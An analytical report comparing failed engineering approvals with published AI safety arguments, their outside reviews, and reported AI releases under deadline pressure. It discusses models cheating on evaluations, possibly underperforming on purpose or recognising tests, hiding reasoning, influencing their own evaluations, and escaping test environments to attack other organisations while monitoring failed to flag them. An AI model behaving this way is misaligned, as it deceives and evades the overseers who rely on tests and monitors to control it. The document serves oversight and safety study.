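In December 2010 Airbus launched a version of its A320 airliner with more efficient engines, and Boeing's customers began to show interest. In response, Boeing chose in 2011 to put new engines on its existing 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX as an amended version of the old design on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

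The FAA had in effect accepted that the changes were safe and that pilots who could fly the previous 737 needed little extra training. But the new engines affected how the aircraft handled, so Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, it kept pushing the nose down and the pilots had to counteract it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes the two resulting crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later, which killed 157.

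Boeing's evidence that MCAS was safe depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise a fault and respond within about four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about the test. AirInsight (2020) reports that the committee also found Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed other concerns about MCAS from its own staff.

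Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Democrats, drawing on whistleblower testimony, called schedule pressure on the programme "visible to all Boeing employees". Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Anyone at Boeing who concluded that pilots needed more training because of MCAS was therefore proposing a change that would be expensive as well as slow.

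The FAA signed the certificate, but Boeing's employees did much of the checking. American law lets the agency delegate this work to a manufacturer's staff, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Delegation uses the engineers who know the aircraft best, and without it the FAA would need many more experts. But the committee reported that when Boeing surveyed the employees doing this work in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied had perceived undue pressure in the job.

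People still disagree about how much delegation was to blame. In January 2020, an expert group appointed by the Department of Transportation judged the system effective and thought the MAX would have been no safer if the FAA had treated it as an entirely new aircraft. Democratic staff produced the House committee's report. The committee's Republican members called it partisan and promised to work with the FAA on any safety problems that experts identified.

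Boeing responded that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and from its own mistakes. The FAA said it would work with the committee on improvements. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them. The admission supports the committee's central complaint, that the FAA approved the aircraft without important information that people at Boeing had.

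After the first crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime of some 45 years if nobody fixed it. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years, and at that rate the chance of at least one within five months is about 13 per cent. The risk in those months was lower because the estimate assumed a much larger fleet than was then flying, but officials still accepted a substantial risk while they waited for the repair. An average of one crash every three years may have seemed to leave them enough time.

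### How the three approvals went wrong

| | Nimrod | Challenger | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people took for granted | An old aircraft was "safe anyway" | The O-rings could survive some damage | Pilots would react in time and need little training |
| Doubt on record | Hazard H73, open and unclassified | Thiokol's written advice to wait | A pilot's slow reaction in the simulator |
| Why it didn't stop approval | The people who signed had not studied the reports | Thiokol withdrew the advice, and senior officials never heard of it | According to the House committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA |
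| What the checkers depended on | BAE's assurance that its work was complete | NASA's continued custom | A salary from Boeing |

Before each of the three approvals, somebody had found or suspected the danger. The searches that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend would therefore not have been enough, because the person who signed either had not heard the doubts or was not persuaded by them. A company can test for this fairly easily by asking its signatory to name the most serious objection anyone has raised. To answer, QinetiQ would have had to open BAE's reports, and NASA's senior officials would have had to ask Thiokol's engineers.

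Challenger is the only one of these cases in which someone clearly reversed the burden of proof in a single meeting. With the Nimrod, the reversal was gradual. People already believed the aircraft was safe, and they came to treat a hazard whose assessment was unfinished as a gap in the paperwork. The 737 MAX similarly inherited some of the credibility of earlier 737s, because the FAA was certifying changes to a familiar aircraft.

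Extra time would have helped some of these approvals more than others. Waiting for warmer weather would probably have saved Challenger on that flight, but not the next shuttle to launch in the cold. The Nimrod's reviewers already had time to read the material and didn't. A longer review of the 737 MAX would have given the FAA more chances to discover how MCAS worked, but Boeing could still have said nothing about the test. Haste did not save Boeing money in the end. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, notes that the crashes grounded its best-selling jet and cost it billions of dollars.

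### Approvals that ended well

Inquiries follow disasters, so they leave out hurried approvals that did no harm. If nine in ten large engineering projects ran under schedule pressure and the pressure made no difference to safety, nine in ten inquiries would still find it, and each might reasonably describe it as part of the background to the accident. To find out whether schedule pressure causes accidents, researchers would also have to know how common it was in projects that went well. The drug and patent studies could make that comparison because their data included approvals with and without later problems.

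Hindsight also affects how ignored warnings are judged. Engineers raise many doubts about complicated machines, and most of the machines go on working. An organisation that stopped for every objection could not operate aircraft. After a crash, the one objection that turned out to be right stands out, and the people who overruled it look more careless than they may have looked at the time. The Nimrod investigators knew that H73 was the hazard that mattered. Baber's team did not know this in 2004, when it rated H73 as one entry in a long list.

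Investigators can disagree even with hindsight. The coroner at the Nimrod inquest thought the fuel had probably come from a different source, and recommended grounding the fleet until the MOD had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected both the finding and the recommendation, and said the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of the legal standard for reducing risk.

Hindsight affects some findings much more than others. Whether H73 was tolerable, or 53°F was the right limit, looks easier to judge once the outcome is known. But anyone could have discovered in 2004 that 40 per cent of the Nimrod's hazards were still open and that its independent adviser had read none of the reports.

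## Published AI safety arguments and their outside reviews

Outside reviewers have published verdicts on several AI safety arguments. Unlike accident inquiries, these reviews did not follow a disaster. Google DeepMind wrote one of the arguments and Anthropic wrote the rest. Both companies chose to publish, so their arguments may be better than those other developers keep private.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

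An AI model schemes if it secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming when used internally, because it lacked the necessary abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the argument has two branches.

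In the first branch, DeepMind claims that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, so that it can act without its overseers noticing. The other is basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what setting it is working in. DeepMind supports this branch with published research and its own scenarios, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions.

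DeepMind bases the stealth requirement on an analogy with employees. It reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to sabotage it.

In the second branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities. The evidence is that the model performed poorly on tasks that stand in for real scheming, much as Larkfield's forty exercises stand in for real cyberattacks.

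If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to scheme, DeepMind only has to show that Gemini lacks one of them. A reader who is 90 per cent sure that it lacks stealth, and independently 90 per cent sure that it lacks situational awareness, can be 99 per cent sure that it lacks at least one. But if a model could do severe harm without stealth, only the evidence about situational awareness counts, and her confidence falls to 90 per cent. The two may also not be independent, since a model that was hiding its abilities might do badly on both sets of tests.

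### What the outside reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 and followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was unsafe. They had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the top-level claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

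The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, publishing its tests and admitting some possible defeaters. But they could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. It had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant use at Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run services that billions of people rely on.

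To challenge the first branch, they looked for cases where severe harm got past ordinary oversight without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

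Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's exceeds it. These accidents are relevant even if DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur could make a harmful change look like an ordinary mistake and might need to get past the checks only once. DeepMind also deliberately made its top-level claim broad enough to cover any severe harm from a misaligned model, however it came about.

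The reviewers rated the test evidence on a five-point scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They found moderate confirmation that Gemini did badly at the stealth tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They gave the situational awareness evidence the same two ratings. They did not put numbers on these judgements, because the tests overlapped and the main dispute was whether the tests resembled real use.

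They also wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they argue that the tests can't support the conclusion that the model lacked a dangerous ability, because the tests measured behaviour on particular tasks and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose.

The second disputes the analogy with employees. A model can work faster than a person and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. Its human overseers may trust it too much, grow tired of false alarms or run out of time. The third says that testing a finished product is never enough for a system that can cause severe harm, and that DeepMind also needed evidence about how it had built the model and how the organisation was run.

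These are serious objections if DeepMind used the safety case to approve a release, but the reviewers could not establish that it had. The model card, which describes the model, cites the safety case, while DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision anyway. That standard may be harsh for what could have been a research paper, but it is the right one for anyone who wants to reuse the argument for a real release.

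Their review is dated 27 April 2026, nearly a year after the safety case. DeepMind had expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, so it had lapsed long before the public could read the criticism.

The review could perhaps have been quicker. Most of the main doubts appeared when the six reviewers first read the case separately, before their detailed analysis. The reviewers say that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Six people working full time could do the same number of hours in about 13 working days, but that covers only one round of criticism, with no time for DeepMind to run new tests or for the reviewers to check its answers.

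### Anthropic's first risk report

Anthropic calls its published arguments risk reports, because they estimate the level of risk without claiming that it meets a fixed standard. The first, a trial run in 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors.

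Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought that Anthropic had overstated some of its evidence. A model might learn to act on a bad goal, or to recognise a test, without writing anything down, which would make Anthropic's checks less informative than they seemed.

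Unlike DeepMind's reviewers, METR could read confidential material and question Anthropic. One of its questions exposed a mistake in Anthropic's account of how it had trained the model. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to look for bad intentions, but if they penalise the model for expressing those intentions during training, it may learn to stop writing them down while behaving just as badly. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

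METR still had to take a good deal on trust. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, and wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers. By publication it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

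An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic's team largely accepted the criticism, though it thought more discussion and time could have settled some of the disagreements.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR published two versions of its next review because Anthropic revised the risk report during the review. Both are titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The first covers the report as METR received it on 11 February, and the second covers the revision of 3 March.

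In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections in both were that Anthropic had not investigated in depth how often the model recognised its tests and how this changed its behaviour, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do alone. METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

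METR had some reason for doubt. While measuring the length of task each model could complete, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating 19 times and the previous model, Opus 4.5, five times. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and checks for the two models. But the cheating showed that Anthropic's efforts to make the model honest had not fully worked.

Anthropic's revision allowed METR to remove two significant and six minor issues. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic looked for the causes of misalignment mainly in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, when earlier stages could also cause it. After the revision, METR fully agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

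Before the revision, METR had dropped three objections and softened a fourth because of other answers that Anthropic gave it in private correspondence. The public can read, for example, that Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, but not what the explanation was.

Anthropic tested how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and found it much better at this than earlier models. In a private answer, it then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

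Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would at least have noticed that no review appeared if Anthropic had used the veto. METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information, and says this did not affect its main conclusions.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development (R&D), which might speed up progress in dangerous technologies. Anthropic argued that the model could not do this because it could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the automated tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

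METR (2026) wrote in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

In the survey, 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 per cent chance. All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent, which would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low.

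Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Some of the five may well have misread the question, but so may some of the 11 who answered "unlikely". Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers, so it could correct mistakes in those but not in the others. METR had no particular reason to think anyone had pressed the five to change their minds, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

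Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had written in its March review that all five had changed their answers, repeating the company's mistake despite having confidential access. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drops this criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, but METR still considers the evidence inadequate.

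METR also pointed out that a model could be dangerous without replacing researchers completely. If it did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously.

### Verdicts after release

All these reviews came out after people were already using the models.

| Model | Released | Developer's argument | Outside review published | Delay after release |
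|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025, as an experimental version | May 2025 | 27 April 2026 | About 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | About five months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | 5 February 2026 | 11 February 2026, first version sent to METR | 12 March 2026 | 35 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated R&D | 5 February 2026 | February 2026 | May 2026 | About three months |

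The delay for Opus 4.6 was partly due to the timing of the review itself. METR began its official review of the sabotage report on 11 February, six days after the release, and sent Anthropic a first draft two weeks later. It began reviewing the R&D section on 6 March.

Outsiders had tested some of these models earlier. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 drew on external testing and pilot use. But a tester can report what a model did without seeing the argument the developer bases on the results. METR does not mention any earlier look at the argument in its account of its Opus 4.6 review.

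A late review can use evidence that wasn't available at launch. METR (2026) acknowledged in its 12 March summary that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations. The strength of this evidence depends on how soon a dangerous model would have led to such incidents or demonstrations.

Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance at launch that the model was dangerous, and 80 per cent of dangerous models would cause a visible incident within five weeks. Five quiet weeks would cut the chance that it was dangerous to about 0.4 per cent. But if only 10 per cent of dangerous models would cause a visible incident that soon, the chance would fall only to 1.8 per cent. Sabotage is likely to be closer to the second case, since a model that had poisoned its successor's training data might leave nothing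 for the public to see. Widespread use is better evidence that the model isn't much more capable than its developer thought, because many people are trying to find out what it can do.

On Feldman and Conee's account, this later evidence could not justify anyone's belief on 5 February. Anthropic had unpublished evidence and privately shared some of it with METR, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company before it could call the R&D risk very low. So Anthropic may have been right about the risk without yet having shown enough to justify its confidence. Releasing the model could still have been reasonable, because that also depends on the consequences of a delay.

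A review after release can still help a company decide whether to keep selling a model, restrict it or withdraw it. It can also improve the next safety argument, as METR's questions about training did. But it can't prevent harm that occurs before the review is finished, and it may soon be out of date. METR's R&D review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished.

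If Larkfield's reviewers report five weeks after the launch, the director can't cite their verdict as a reason for signing. She could release the model to a few customers first and widen access only if the reviewers approve, as long as she is willing to withdraw the model if they object.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

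This could solve some of the earlier problems. Evaluators who are already inside can question staff while a model is in training instead of waiting for a finished report. They may also notice something that nobody thought to put in it.

Anthropic may have given employee-level access to too few independent researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement and hopes it will become standard. Krell would also rather have the arrangement than not, but regards it as a pilot.

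Reviewers' independence is also a problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, even advisers paid a flat fee leaned towards their client's side. Accenture has more at stake than those advisers did, because a harsh verdict could damage a valuable partnership.

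METR's next reviews show the benefits and limits of greater access. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the R&D section anyway, as part of a wider investigation. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

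That was in November, 113 days after the date the report covered, and the delay used up time that an early warning is supposed to give people to prepare. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' findings, as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

Outsiders can't properly check either judgement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable and partly about safety, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and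 could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk estimate in all four reviews. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning and contradicted the company about the threshold, so it may have agreed simply because the models were low-risk. But readers can't tell from four agreements whether METR would reject an unsound estimate.

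### Late tests and earlier decisions

The DeepMind reviewers' third counter-case, that tests of a finished product are not enough, resembles a broader criticism by Feakins and colleagues. They object that in AI safety cases, developers typically argue that a model is safe to release because they found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument for its safety.

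For an AI model, those decisions might include changing the training data so that the model learns less about making weapons. Before building a new kind of model, managers might also consider whether it would be more capable but harder to monitor. If Larkfield recorded such decisions as it made them, its director would have more to rely on than nine exercises out of forty.

Feakins and colleagues think the point undermines the usual reason AI researchers give for adopting safety cases, which is that dangerous industries have long used them. If AI researchers leave out the methods those industries use, they can't claim the same record of success.

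Aircraft engineers understand how their design decisions affect an engine, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model. Reviewers might therefore learn less about a model from a careful training record than from a good test. Late tests are still needed for this reason, but reviews should cover the earlier decisions too. METR's question about training pressure, for example, concerned one of those decisions, and the answer changed how much anyone could infer from the model's written reasoning.

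Some AI researchers have also started to act on the criticism. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development, though in little detail. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 likewise bases part of its argument on how the company trained the model. It describes a scan of the training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, but staff did a basic check of those by hand.

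### Whether writing a safety case harms reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers have long made similar complaints about safety cases that only confirm what their writers already believe. They see a good safety case as a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so they think Greenblatt's complaint applies to bad practice. But the Nimrod team could draw on decades of British experience and still wrote a safety case that Haddon-Cave called a paper exercise. If experienced organisations often write bad safety cases, a company that is new to the method and in a hurry may do no better.

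Anthropic's survey gives some support to Greenblatt's worry. In the survey's title and introduction, Anthropic told employees that their answers would help to rule a dangerous level of ability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". The conclusion the company expected therefore affected how it collected the evidence. Anthropic wrote this up as a risk report, so replacing safety cases with risk reports doesn't remove the problem.

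On the other hand, Anthropic discovered its mistake about training pressure because it had written down its argument and METR had asked about it. In August it also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Collecting more evidence without writing an argument might not have exposed the mistake, because nobody would have had to say what the evidence was supposed to prove. A company could get some of the benefit of both approaches by having one team collect evidence before another writes the argument, provided the launch date leaves time for the second team to ask the first for more.

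## What is known of AI releases made, delayed or stopped under a deadline

Outside reviewers can read a developer's safety argument, but they are seldom present when managers decide how long to test. The public learns about those decisions from company announcements, documents that reporters have seen, and people who speak to reporters anonymously. The type of source behind each claim matters because each has different weaknesses. A company chooses what to announce, a leaked email may be one message from a long exchange, and an anonymous employee may have a grievance.

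### The warnings at OpenAI

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

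The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concern, but they rely on those employees, whom they don't name, for what happened afterwards. The full article, which DT Next reprinted, doesn't make clear whether the reporters read the executives' answer or only heard about it. That answer is the most important part of the story because it is the part that involves the release date.

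Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". In the quoted remarks, he neither confirms nor denies that executives cited release dates. The New York Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

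If the account is accurate, the executives answered a question about safety by citing the schedule. They could have said that the monitoring was good enough, or that they knew it was weak and accepted the risk. The reporters may, however, have summarised a longer answer that gave better reasons.

### Whether the deadline caused the breach

OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reporters say this happened after the warnings but don't claim that the release dates caused it.

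The dates caused the breach only if three things are true: executives refused better monitoring because of the dates, OpenAI would otherwise have installed it before the test that went wrong, and it would have caught the models in time. If each were 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 34 per cent.

The emails may not have been about the models that escaped, because the employees wrote them months earlier about OpenAI's newest models at that time. Fortune (2026) identifies the escaped models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

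*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also deliberately switched off safeguards for the test. This is common when testing a model's abilities, so the test might have been run the same way without a deadline. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

A company can, however, monitor a model closely without making it refuse anything. Gioino reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. This supports the employees' complaint, but it doesn't show that the improvements they wanted would have worked.

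OpenAI may also have had a more general problem with security. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. The chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, another group reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. The group says little happened until one of its members contacted people he knew at OpenAI. Neither case involved a known launch date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of OpenAI, blames very bad security and sloppy training. A company that is always racing its rivals may neglect security even when no launch is near, much as the Nimrod team neglected its safety case without a launch date to meet.

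Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. These companies may be under similar pressure, or they may have copied the same poor testing practice. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that switching off cyber safeguards and doing too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, but he didn't name any.

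The New York Times report is therefore fairly good evidence that release dates influenced how OpenAI's executives treated a warning, but much weaker evidence that the dates caused the breach.

### Earlier reports of hurried testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The testing took one week, and the company sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began. The accounts came mostly from unnamed sources.

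OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its staff. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the schedule was squeezed and that this wasn't the best way to do it. Employees had expected the model to pass, and they may have been right. Even so, OpenAI planned the party before it had the results, so it had already made up its mind, and Clifford would say that this makes a fair inquiry harder.

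In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with the model o3. A person who had tested the older GPT-4 said they had six months to do so, and that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Fewer days need not mean less testing, because a program can run in an afternoon what once took a team a month. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of. To find the abilities that took two months to discover in GPT-4, people may have had to experiment with the model until something surprised them.

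The Financial Times also reported a complaint that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. The company said the versions were basically identical. If so, the difference doesn't matter, but somebody also has to find time before the launch to check that they are.

Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that staff under time pressure used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it had found no sign of coherent dangerous goals and the model had only a limited ability to commit sabotage. That reasoning is partly circular if the model also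 helped with the tests behind those findings.

Anthropic published this admission voluntarily and gained nothing obvious by it, so it is more credible than an equally frank anonymous remark. The admission covers only one part of the work, and Anthropic did not say that it had skipped a test or that more time would have changed a result.

### How long outside testers had

The Opus 4.6 system card also gives dates for one outside group, Apollo Research, which received an early version of the model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another version two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, so Apollo had eight full working days before the launch. The guidance with the European code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks.

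Apollo found that the model often remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. More tests of the same kind would not have solved this problem. Designing better ones takes time, and Anthropic launched within two weeks.

The effect of a short access period depends on how long faults take to find. If a team takes 60 days on average to find a serious fault, its chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−t/60), by the same reasoning as for patent examiners.

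| Model | Time testers had | Source of the figure | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months | Anonymous account | About 95% |
| o3 | Less than a week, for some testers | Anonymous accounts | Below 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 days, for Apollo | Company statement | About 18% |

The last column illustrates the effect of time and is not an estimate for these models. Different groups may also get very different access to the same model. METR, for example, also tested o3, and wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and with only simple tools, so the model could probably do better with more effort.

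The usefulness of testing time depends on much more than its length. A tester who can see the model's full reasoning and send unlimited requests may learn more in a week than another learns in a month with a restricted account. It also matters whether the developer would act on a bad result that arrived on the last day. Still, a developer could easily publish the day each group got access, which version it received and when the model went on sale. Outside review of the safety argument, as opposed to tests of the model, can start even later. METR's formal review for Opus 4.6 began only after the release.

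### OpenAI's pauses in August

There is also evidence that safety concerns can delay a release. After OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

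Later that month, OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security reports that after the breach, OpenAI also stopped research in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restarted each kind of work only after checking it separately. In August, many tasks were still waiting for more secure computers. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored activity by 20 per cent, and said that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

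OpenAI began to release the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) confirms that the company had slowed the release to add safety testing. OpenAI limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The launch was probably delayed by less than four weeks, because it came 27 days after the August announcement and OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway.

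OpenAI claims in its system card that Astra respects safety limits and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It tested this partly by simulating more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. A few extra weeks can provide time for this kind of work, although OpenAI may have planned some of it before the delay.

OpenAI is the only source for all of this, including the costs. Its account is fairly credible, because the company is unlikely to invent delays that might worry its investors. But the pauses followed a breach that had already attracted much attention, so they show that OpenAI will accept delays after something has gone publicly wrong. The New York Times report covers what OpenAI's executives did when only their own staff were worried.

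### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next decision concerned test results for a particular model, so it is harder to dismiss as a reaction to one incident. On Monday 28 September 2026, the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched that month. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was due to open its annual developer conference the next morning. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, aiming for October.

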